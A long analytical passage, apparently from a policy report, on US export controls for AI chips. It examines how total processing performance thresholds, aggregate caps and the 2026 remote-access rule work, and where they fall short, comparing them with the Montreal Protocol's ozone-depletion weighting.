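A disputed report from August 2026 describes another way to stay within the rules. Liu's article in The Information, *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, said that Nvidia would start shipping a specially tailored chip to Chinese customers by the end of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, the reported product was a "language processing unit," which helps a main processor generate a model's output. Nvidia had supposedly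 left the silicon unchanged, because the chip already met US rules, and had rewritten the software to work with processors available in China. Nvidia called the report incorrect and said it had no such sales in China and no plans for a China-specific version. If the report was right, Nvidia did not need to reduce the chip's performance, because the thresholds had never covered this kind of chip.

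### Does redesign show that the thresholds failed?

Gupta and colleagues see this history as evidence that hardware-based controls are futile, and call them "leaky proxies." They expect companies to keep producing chips that fall slightly below any threshold the government sets, partly because the Chinese market for gaming hardware alone was worth about $33 billion in 2023. They also argue that better software lets Chinese developers do advanced work on these weaker chips.

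Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. It matched or beat leading open models on several tests, and Tencent said it trained the model on H20s. To use the chips more efficiently, Tencent gave the model a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. Tencent also did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to divide the model and its training data structures among many chips.

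The evidence that Tencent used H20s is good but indirect. Gupta and colleagues examined the training code and ruled out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards. They could not tell an H20 from an A100 or H100 this way, so the claim depends on Tencent's own statement. Tencent had openly named A100s in connection with an earlier model, which suggests that it didn't habitually conceal restricted chips.

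Hunyuan-Large doesn't clearly show that the thresholds are futile. Gupta and colleagues write that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its TPP is 15 percent of the H100's. If both chips run equally close to their peak speeds, a job for 1,000 H100s needs about 6,700 H20s. The same software also works on H100s, so it doesn't close the gap between companies with H100s and those without.

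Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that more efficient methods also improve the largest models, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead. They propose chips with a built-in processor that can prove how people are using them, and cite 3A090 as evidence that regulators can define the relevant chips well enough. In their view, the October 2023 definition "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips," and widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention.

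The disagreement is partly about what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China behind the United States, more efficient training for everyone leaves the gap roughly intact. But if the danger starts once a model reaches a certain level of ability, for example in weapons design, better software can let developers reach that level with H20s, regardless of what American companies do. Gupta and colleagues have the stronger case on the second view.

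Aarne and Petrie support their claim about smuggling with two references and no data of their own. Their reasoning is plausible, since buyers have less reason to pay for smuggled chips when they can legally buy something almost as good. But Gupta and colleagues cite 2023 Reuters reporting on an underground market in China for restricted Nvidia chips while the nearly identical A800 was still legal. Smuggling alone therefore does not prove that a threshold separates strong chips from weak ones. It would be better evidence if buyers in China paid far more for a smuggled H100 than for a legal H20, which would suggest that they did not consider the H20 a close substitute.

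Seven of the nine Nvidia products came after the new definition in 2023, so lawful redesign continued, but Nvidia had to give up more performance. The A800 and H800 lost none of their TPP, while the H20 lost 85 percent of the H100's. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the Nvidia chip with the highest TPP in the United States, with the best chip that Nvidia could export freely. The B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip allowed under the 2022 test, and 23.6 times that of the best chip allowed under the later thresholds. It also offered about five times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, so an H20 buyer would have to spend much more to match it.

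The government's decision to restrict the H20 in April 2025, the same month the paper came out, is evidence against Aarne and Petrie's verdict. If the 2023 definition had covered all the relevant chips, officials would not have needed to restrict the H20 on other grounds. The definition seems to have worked for the arithmetic that dominates training, but it did not measure memory or interconnect. "Futile" is therefore too strong a word, though Aarne and Petrie's verdict was too generous.

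### Gaming or the intended effect

A weaker chip that complies with the rules is an example of gaming only if its score has fallen but the harm has not. Nvidia's products differ a good deal by this standard.

The A800 and H800 are the clearest examples. Nvidia lowered their interconnect bandwidth enough to take them out of the export rule, but BIS concluded that they could still train AI models nearly as well as the original A100 and H100.

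For training, the H20 looks more like what the threshold was meant to produce. It does about a seventh of the arithmetic, and a buyer who wants to make up the difference has to pay for more chips, electricity and networking. The switch from CFCs to HCFCs similarly lowered the score by reducing the harm. For running models, where memory speed often matters more, the H20's low TPP greatly overstates how much weaker it is, so it looks much more like an attempt to game the threshold.

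The RTX 5090D is probably close to what a regulator would want from a gaming card, because AI users lose 29 percent of the peak speed while gamers lose little.

The RTX 4090D is different because its score is fairly accurate. Nvidia removed 11 percent of the cores, TPP fell by 11 percent, and the card became roughly that much less useful for AI. But that reduction took the card below the threshold, so it was no longer controlled. If BIS used TPP as a weight within a capped total, as the Montreal Protocol uses ODP, each 4090D would count for 11 percent less than a 4090.

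## Rules that cap the combined processing performance of many chips

Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued three rules that add up the total processing performance (TPP) of many chips, much as the Montreal Protocol adds up ODP-tonnes. Export officials tried something similar with whole computers in the 1990s and had to keep raising the limits.

### Earlier limits on whole computers

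In the 1990s, the United States and its allies rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter took each processor's peak speed and multiplied it by an adjustment for the length of the numbers it handled:

L = 1/3 + (bit length / 96)

A 64-bit processor got full credit for its speed and a 32-bit one got two-thirds. The exporter then added the processors together, counting the fastest in full and each of the others at 75 percent or less, presumably because processors lose time when they share work. A computer with four processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each, all using one memory, scored

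1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

TPP has no such discount, so a hundred chips count as exactly a hundred times one.

The limits applied to one computer at a time, and ordinary computers soon reached them. In 1996, exporting a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in China or Russia required a license. The US government announced increases in this limit to 12,300 in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in 2001, and to 190,000 in 2002, about 27 times the 1996 level.

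Buyers could also link small computers. In 1994, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker at NASA built a "Beowulf" cluster by linking 16 ordinary processors over an ordinary network, and many laboratories copied the idea. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective because countries could link many uncontrolled computers to exceed the limit.

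In 2006, BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which uses explicit weights. An exporter multiplies each processor's speed, in trillions of 64-bit operations per second, by 0.9 if it is a vector processor (a type common in supercomputers of the time) and by 0.3 if it is not. A computer with 200 ordinary processors, each performing 0.01 trillion operations per second, has an APP of

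200 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.6.

This score was below the original limit of 0.75. With 200 vector processors of the same speed, the score would be 1.8. But the formula combines processors only if they share memory through hardware, so the limit still doesn't apply to a cluster that relies on a network and software. BIS had raised the APP limit to 29 by 2018.

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distinguished adjusted peak performance (APP), which describes the performance of many chips, from total processing performance (TPP), which describes that of one. APP also ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which is most of what AI chips do. BIS therefore had to limit large AI systems by adding up the TPP of their chips.

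### National quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came closest to using TPP as the Montreal Protocol uses ODP. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Eighteen places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have had nearly free access to AI chips. China and other arms-embargoed countries would have had almost none. Most other countries would each have received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

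790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

A country could instead have imported about 158,000 A100s, or about 14,100 of Nvidia's newer B300s, each with a TPP of roughly 56,000. Under a quota of 50,000 chips of any kind, a country could have obtained three and a half times as much TPP by choosing B300s over H100s. A quota in TPP removes that advantage, just as a cap in ODP-tonnes stops a country from replacing each tonne of a weak chemical with a tonne of a strong one.

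A company could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without using its country's quota. This would have weakened the national quota, because thirty companies buying their full allowance for one year would have imported 807 million TPP, more than the country's quota for all three years. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country's total includes what its small factories produce.

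The quota also counted only chips that BIS already controlled individually, so less powerful chips added nothing to the total. An H20, with a TPP of 2,368, would have counted as zero rather than as 15 percent of an H100. By contrast, the Protocol's annexes include chemicals with very low ODPs, and every tonne of them adds to the total.

BIS also required some buyers in the 18 favored places to certify that they would not move the chips elsewhere or rent them to users elsewhere, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. If a shipment took the cumulative total above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the chips left.

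The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, objected to the whole scheme. SIA (2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that officials had developed it without formally consulting industry. It also disputed BIS's claim that the rule would not affect most AI technology.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how buyers would have responded to a national TPP quota or how quickly they would have found its loopholes.

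### The limit of half of US shipments

The January 2026 policy that allows some H200 sales to China includes another limit on combined TPP. An exporter must show that the "aggregate TPP" it sends to China and Macau is no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count starts on the date the product first went on sale there.

This looks like a weighted cap, but the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to "the same advanced computing commodities," which the exporter identifies by their TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The introduction to the rule likewise compares shipments of a product to China with US shipments "of that product." If every chip on both sides of the comparison is identical, the limit is

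(units to China × TPP) ≤ 0.5 × (US units × TPP).

TPP cancels out, leaving

units to China ≤ 0.5 × US units.

If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to US customers, it can send 500,000 to China, and that number would be the same if the H200 had twice the TPP. Similarly, methyl bromide's ODP has no effect on its limit, because methyl bromide is the only substance in its group.

TPP would matter if BIS let an exporter combine several products under one limit. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 H200s in the United States and 100,000 of a weaker chip with a TPP of 5,000. With separate limits, it can send 50,000 of each to China. With a combined limit, the total would still be about 1.04 billion TPP, but the company could use all of it on about 65,800 H200s. The phrase "aggregate TPP" would make more sense under this reading, but the rest of the text fits separate limits better.

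The limit also moves in the opposite direction from the Montreal Protocol's caps, which started from a country's past use and fell to zero. The chip limit grows with every sale to a US customer and stops growing once US customers move on to a newer model.

BIS wrote that it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The limit only partly serves that goal because it counts only licensed chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The exporter's total omits those chips, just as countries' reported production omitted secretly made CFC-11.

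### The 12 million TPP threshold for data centers

For years, US export rules did not cover rented computing power. BIS stated in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying it through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

According to Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The same requirement applies if a data center later changes its business, and centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

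Only the computing power that these customers receive counts toward the 12 million, so a center with 100,000 H100s can rent a few hundred to Chinese companies without a license. Above the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case. The rule therefore applies a threshold to a TPP-weighted total, but it doesn't cap how much China can rent worldwide.

*美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*, an article from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s or H200s. 757 H100s have a combined TPP of 11,984,824, and a 758th takes the total past 12 million. The table gives the same calculation for other chips, using manufacturers' published speeds.

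| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips without a license |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 214 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72. Two racks are well under the threshold, and three exceed it by less than 1 percent. For the next generation, Rubin, Nvidia has announced 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training models, which would mean a TPP of 140,000 and a maximum of 85 chips. For running models, it has announced 50,000 trillion. If that speed counts in full, TPP rises to 200,000 and the maximum falls to 60 chips, less than one rack.

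The rule permits the same computing power even as these numbers fall. But a customer whose needs grow with the industry's will eventually reach 12 million TPP. The old limits on whole computers came under the same pressure, and officials raised them in response.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips run. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year gets twelve times as much calculation as one that rents them for a month, though both have the same TPP. An annual cap in ODP-tonnes limits an amount, so a factory can't get around it by running for longer. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. Since the H800 has the same TPP as the H100, 757 H100s could do that much work in about five months, if they ran equally efficiently. The largest training runs now need far more than this. 钛媒体 considers 12 million TPP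 low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that developers use for leading models, and expects smaller training jobs and inference to continue below it.

### Splitting the work between sites

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers. The 7,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 111 million, nine times the threshold, but none of the ten centers needs a license.

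BIS anticipated part of this problem by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole." The links can be purely digital, so sites in different countries can count as one. This closes the gap that APP left for clusters connected by software.

The test still leaves room for lawful redesign. If a group of sites has to meet every part of the description, an operator might fall outside it by giving up one feature, such as replicating data between sites. A customer could also rent from two operators and coordinate the work with its own software. Neither operator would have linked anything, and the two might not know about each other. Because the requirement depends on what the parties know, it may be hard to apply here.

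Whether splitting the work counts as gaming depends on what the chips are for. A company that trains one large model across distant sites loses capability because the connections are slow, though methods that exchange results less often reduce the loss. If the company is instead answering users' questions with a finished model, each site can run its own copy. The company would keep nearly all its computing power, so splitting the work to avoid the license would clearly be gaming.

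The rule's effect also depends on whether a data center must add its customers' chips together. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity" based in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies." If BIS counts each customer separately, a single site could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese firms, but if it counts them together, the second firm would put the site over the threshold.

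The Montreal Protocol avoids these questions because it adds up each country's total production. Ten factories making 100 tonnes each count as 1,000 tonnes, whether or not they are connected. To do the same for rented chips, BIS would need to add up what each customer rents from every provider in the world, and the providers would have to report those rentals.

The rule covers only chips and computers that BIS already controls, so companies could also avoid it by using weaker chips. A foreign data center could apparently install 10,000 H20s, which have a combined TPP of 23.7 million, and rent them all to Chinese companies without needing a license under this rule.

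### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies because it considers them less of a security threat. According to 钛媒体, the exemption does not cover training or running generative AI.

The exception makes the rule more accurate, but a customer can switch the same chips between a recommender system and a language model by loading different software. A data center that relies on the exception would have to monitor what its customers run. A customer who claims to run a recommender but secretly trains a language model is breaking the rule. The two may also become harder to distinguish, since some companies now build recommenders with the same kind of neural network that generates text.

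A company could also benefit from the exception lawfully. Suppose a Chinese social media company has 10,000 AI chips at home and uses half for recommendations and half to train language models. It could move the recommendation work to an exempt data center abroad and use the 5,000 freed chips for training. The foreign center would comply with the exception, but the company would have twice as many chips for the work that worries BIS. Quarantine uses of methyl bromide have no close equivalent, because fumigating imported fruit in one place does not produce more of the gas for use on farms.

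### Industry's response to the 2026 rule

Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the rule, and Morrison Foerster suggests they focus on the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. The firm advises cloud companies with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. 钛媒体 notes that this can leave expensive equipment idle, because an operator can no longer give spare capacity to whoever needs it. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable."

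SIA complained that officials wrote the Diffusion Rule without formally consulting industry, and the 2026 rule may draw a similar complaint. BIS put the 2026 rule into effect before the comment period and, unusually, stated in its press release (BIS, 2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such a thing before.

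### The H100-equivalent as a reference unit

Some proposals for international agreements count chips in H100-equivalents. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race toward superintelligent AI, published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member countries would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities and let inspectors monitor it. Sixteen H100-equivalents have a combined TPP of about 253,000, roughly 2 percent of BIS's threshold for data centers. The draft also defines a cluster more broadly, counting together unnetworked chips in the same place and distant chips with fast enough connections.

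An H100-equivalent is a reference unit much like a tonne of CFC-11. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832, so an A100 is worth 0.32, an H20 0.15 and a B300 about 3.5. The choice of reference chip doesn't affect how chips trade off against one another. If negotiators used the A100 instead, every chip's value would rise by a factor of 3.2, and so would a cap that allowed the same amount of computing power. The Montreal Protocol could have used CFC-113 as its reference in the same way.

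CFC-11 and the H100 are imperfect reference units for different reasons. CFC-11 is a single compound, but scientists have to estimate how it behaves in the atmosphere. In 2014 they raised their estimate of its lifetime from 45 to 52 years, which by itself would lower the ODP of every other gas by about 13 percent. Nvidia publishes the H100's peak speed but sells more than one version under that name. The version on a standard plug-in card has a TPP of only about 12,100, almost a quarter below the usual figure. A treaty limit of "16 H100s" would be ambiguous by nearly 60,000 TPP, so negotiators would do better to write the TPP figure into the text.

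The harm one unit can do is also less stable for chips. A tonne of CFC-11 released today destroys roughly as much ozone as a tonne released in 1990. Sixteen H100s can train a more capable model each year as developers find better methods, even though their TPP never changes. If a treaty aimed to keep models below a certain level of ability, its members would have to keep lowering the limit.

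## Whether processing performance tracks the harm that chip controls aim to prevent

BIS restricts AI chips because of what military and intelligence services could do with advanced models, but total processing performance (TPP) measures only a chip's peak speed at arithmetic. Connecting the two takes at least four premises:

1. A chip with a higher TPP does more useful AI work.
2. More useful work produces more capable AI.
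3. Both relations stay steady enough for a fixed threshold to keep its meaning.
4. More capable AI in a given holder's hands means more harm.

The argument for ozone depletion potential (ODP) is much shorter, because a tonne of gas released into the air destroys a roughly predictable amount of ozone.

### From peak speed to useful work

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. It can fetch and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

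shortest possible time = the larger of (operations / peak speed) and (bytes / memory bandwidth)

TPP reflects only a chip's peak arithmetic speed. This is usually the right measure for training. The chip processes many thousands of words together and can use each number it fetches from memory for all of them, so arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck.

A finished model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but with a single user it does only one multiplication and one addition per weight. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20* that chips reach 30 to 50 percent of their peak speed in training but only about 10 percent when generating text.

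Meta's Llama 2 13B has 13 billion weights, which take up 26 GB at 16 bits each. The H20, Nvidia's reduced chip for China, can read 4,000 GB per second, so its limit for one user is

4,000 / 26 ≈ 154 tokens per second.

The H100 can read 3,350 GB per second, which gives a limit of 129. The H20 is 19 percent faster, although it has 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

That advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can read the weights once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with each user. The table applies the formula to both chips.

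| Users served at once | H20 limit (tokens per second) | H100 limit (tokens per second) | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 129 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 2,460 | 2,060 | 1.19 |
| 64 | 5,690 | 8,250 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 5,690 | 33,000 | 0.17 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users, but the H20 probably stays ahead past that number because the calculation leaves out the key-value cache, the model's stored record of each conversation. Each user needs a separate cache, which Somala notes can be larger than the model itself for long texts. The chip has to read the cache for every token, and large caches also limit how many users it can serve at once.

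#### The H20 and H100 in tests

The claim that the H20 runs language models over 20 percent faster than the H100 goes back to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). Nvidia had samples at the time but had not begun mass production. The figure may be a projection, since it nearly equals the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cited the figure in April 2025 and added that the H100 is much better for the main stage of training. Somala says the H20's advantage applies to small batches, meaning few requests at once, and reports that the H20 has a 25 percent shorter delay between tokens and 20 percent higher peak output.

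A test on the developer site BestHub found a smaller advantage for the H20. It ran Llama 2 13B on single chips with 16-bit numbers, batches of 16 and three combinations of input and output length. On average, the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100 and 1.8 times as fast as the A100. It took longer than either to read the prompt, which a chip can process all at once, but generated the answer faster. These averages are about what the formula predicts for 16 users once the time for reading prompts is included.

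The H200 is a cleaner test of TPP because it has the same logic die and TPP as the H100. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, the H200 produced 79 percent more tokens per chip when each user received 38 tokens per second, and 115 percent more at 58 tokens per second. Its memory bandwidth is only 43 percent higher, so bandwidth does not explain the whole difference. The H200 also has 141 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H100, which probably lets it serve more users at once.

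Some chips perform worse than their TPP and memory bandwidth suggest. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP but, according to DeepSeek's researchers, 60 percent of its performance. McGuire treats this as evidence about training, while Somala describes it as a result for inference, the running of finished models. Memory can't explain the shortfall, because the two chips have nearly the same bandwidth. McGuire cites poor reliability, and the Institute for Progress cites software that malfunctions and is hard to fix.

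| Chips compared | Ratio of TPP | Ratio of inference speed |
|---|---|---|
| H20 to H100 | 0.15 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| H20 to A100 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| Ascend 910C to H100 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| H200 to H100 | 1.0 | 1.8 to 2.1 |

#### Links and software

TPP also leaves out the links between chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips, each with about 2.5 times the TPP of an H200, through links of 1,800 GB/s. Nvidia reports a 15-fold gain over the H200 on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and credits the links, 4-bit arithmetic and memory. In other marketing it has advertised a 30-fold gain, which the Institute for Progress considers a best case. After adjusting for price, the institute estimates that the two generations are nearly equal for many inference jobs, with Blackwell up to 5 times better on the jobs that suit it best and 1.5 times better for training.

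Better software can change performance by similar factors on the same chip. Nvidia reports that software alone cut the cost of running the model gpt-oss-120b from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months. Software can also change which specification matters. DeepSeek found a way to shrink the key-value cache by more than 90 percent, and Somala explains that this moves short and medium-length jobs from being limited by memory toward being limited by arithmetic. TPP therefore becomes a better guide to performance on those jobs.

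An ozone metric built like TPP would be the number of chlorine atoms in a tonne of gas, regardless of how many reach the stratosphere. HCFC-22 would score 0.53 relative to CFC-11, instead of its actual ODP of 0.034. Scientists calculating ODPs also account for each gas's lifetime and the share of its chlorine that it releases. An estimate of real performance would add roughly the same kind of correction to TPP.

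### From useful work to AI capability

TPP is a rate, whereas training a model takes a total amount of arithmetic:

training operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Tencent reportedly used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train Hunyuan-Large. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 2,700 H20s would take about eight months to perform that many operations, and the same number of H100s would take 38 days. A limit on TPP therefore makes a given model slower or more expensive to train, but a buyer willing to wait can still train it.

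There is good evidence that more training arithmetic produces better models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as training operations increase. Performance on particular tasks improves less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think the scoring causes such jumps, because a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual progress. They may be right, but exact answers often matter, since a nearly correct weapon design, for example, could be useless.

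McGuire estimates that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Companies' willingness to pay for that growth also suggests that more computing power helps.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, because developers keep finding more efficient algorithms and cheaper ways to run models. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model for far less money than its American rivals. But McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. Both claims can be true, because a company that does more with each chip still wants more chips.

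Somala suggests that efficiency could cancel out the hardware gap. If China had one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but used it 30 times more efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if American companies don't copy the more efficient methods. DeepSeek releases its models openly, so a 30-fold advantage would be hard to keep.

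The bigger problem for TPP is that capability now depends heavily on inference as well as training. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and tend to do better when they have more computing power for this. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, generate text almost continuously. Developers also use inference during training, to produce artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. IFP cites a forecast from early 2025 that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing power as training by 2026. If that is roughly right, most AI work is now inference, for which TPP is a worse guide than it is for training. The failure of the present thresholds to cover the H20 would then matter more than it seemed to in 2023, when BIS set them mainly with training in mind.

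### How the relation changes over time

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years, or every 1.32 years when counting only the best chip of each year. At the slower rate, speed increases by a factor of about 4.3 in three years. A fixed threshold of 4,800 TPP still allows the same absolute performance after that time, but the best exportable chip has less than a quarter of its former performance relative to the best chip in the United States. A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary products over time, which is why officials had to keep raising the older limits on whole computers.

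Memory bandwidth grew more slowly, doubling about every 3.4 years. The ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth therefore rose by about a third each year. When generating text, a newer chip leaves more of its arithmetic power unused than an older one does, so TPP increasingly overstates the difference between them for that work.

Better algorithms allow chips below a threshold to do more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training computing power every nine months. The research dates from before 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so the current rate could be quite different. At the estimated rate, after three years a chip can do what once took 16 times as much computing power. Officials who wanted to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability would then need to lower a total processing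 performance threshold of 4,800 to 300. Those who only wanted to preserve an American lead could leave the threshold unchanged, since better algorithms help both sides.

The shift to shorter number formats complicates this further, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length and so usually gives a chip no credit for the extra speed these formats allow. Suppose two chips each have a TPP of 4,000. One handles only 16-bit numbers and does 250 trillion operations per second. The other can also do 500 trillion at 8 bits or 1,000 trillion at 4 bits. If developers learn to get equally good results with 4-bit numbers, the second chip does four times as much useful work as the first, even though their TPPs are equal. McGuire gives this as one reason TPP understates Nvidia's lead over Huawei, whose best chips could not natively handle 8-bit or 4-bit formats at the end of 2025.

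A chip that is unusually fast at 4 bits has the reverse problem. Nvidia's B300 does 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, more than three times as many. Its TPP is therefore 56,000 instead of 36,000. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress found that even developers with Blackwell chips mostly used 8-bit arithmetic, and it knew of none that had used 4-bit arithmetic at scale to train large models. For a developer who uses 8-bit arithmetic, the official score overstates the B300's performance by more than half. The choice of format also affects comparisons between countries. The Institute projected that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain between 21 and 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether it counted 8-bit or 4-bit speeds.

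Ozone chemistry changes much more slowly than AI algorithms do. In the 1989 model runs, a century of plausible atmospheric change raised HCFC-22's ODP by about a third. At the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a change that large would take less than four months.

### From capability to harm

The harm from a chip depends mostly on who uses it and for what, unlike the damage from a tonne of CFC-11. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own rules reflect this. Its January 2026 policy on the H200 requires an exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The November 2026 rule on rented chips also depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster.

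The number of chips in one place can also matter. A separate rule restricts even chips that fall outside 3A090 if they will go into a Chinese "supercomputer," which BIS defines by its combined speed and physical size. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would meet that definition. Three Chinese companies had ordered roughly 1.3 million H20s and would have had to split them among almost 500 clusters to stay below the threshold. In April 2025, officials imposed a license requirement on every H20 sold to China, although the risk they cited to Nvidia was about a particular use, that the chips would end up in a supercomputer.

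A trained model can also cause harm on hardware other than the chips used to train it, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run it elsewhere. The January 2026 policy therefore bars cloud customers from passing weights trained on the exported chips to users the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Such a rule cannot cover models that developers publish openly. An army could download one of these models and would then need chips only to run it, which an H20 may do as well as an H100.

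Even for a single hostile user, harm may not rise in proportion to computing power. Suppose a model becomes useful for designing a pathogen only after 10²⁶ training operations. A model trained with 90 percent of that computing power would add nothing to the danger, and a second model that reached the threshold would add very little. Harm from cyberattacks might rise more steadily, because twice as many chips can run twice as many automated attackers. A single number for each chip can't track harm in both cases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* accepts that computing power is not a precise indicator of harm and recommends using it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

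### What TPP does well

Export licensing can work as that kind of filter. Officials review proposed exports of chips above the threshold and can ask about the buyer, so TPP only has to identify which chips need a closer look. That is much easier than predicting harm from TPP alone.

Total processing performance is a practical measure for export controls because engineers can calculate it from a chip's design before the chip is manufactured. Two engineers with the same design should get the same answer, so an exporter has little room to dispute the result. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* makes a similar case for limits on the number of operations used to train a model, which developers can estimate in advance and regulators can verify afterward.

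Nobody has to forecast what the buyer will do, either. Such forecasts would be unreliable, because developers have used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years, and in that time a data center could switch from serving an online shop to serving a weapons laboratory.

TPP also sets an upper limit on how fast a fixed number of chips can do arithmetic, because no software can make a chip exceed its peak speed. For jobs limited by arithmetic, which still include most large-scale training, a low TPP reliably indicates low performance, although a chip with a high TPP may still perform poorly. This reasoning does not extend to jobs limited by memory, which is why the 2023 thresholds did not cover the H20.

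### Possible improvements and their costs

The most obvious change is to add memory bandwidth to the controls. By bandwidth, the H20 would score slightly higher than the H100, and the H200 would score 43 percent higher. Both comparisons match the inference test results much more closely than TPP does. In 2025, IFP suggested two options. BIS could restrict any data-center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory if that memory already needs a license when sold alone. This would reuse existing definitions, but the restriction would be hard to adjust. BIS could instead set a separate bandwidth threshold, which officials could update more easily.

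The government has since moved toward the second approach, first with the H20 letter and then with the bandwidth limit in the January 2026 policy. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that higher bandwidth also helps with training, because it lets developers train larger models and use each chip more efficiently. However, a bandwidth limit on all chips would also hurt ordinary buyers, since Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card already exceeds the 1,400 GB/s that the company treated as its limit in 2025. Such a limit also doesn't account for memory capacity, which probably explains much of the H200's lead, and designers can trim bandwidth to just below a threshold as easily as they can trim TPP.

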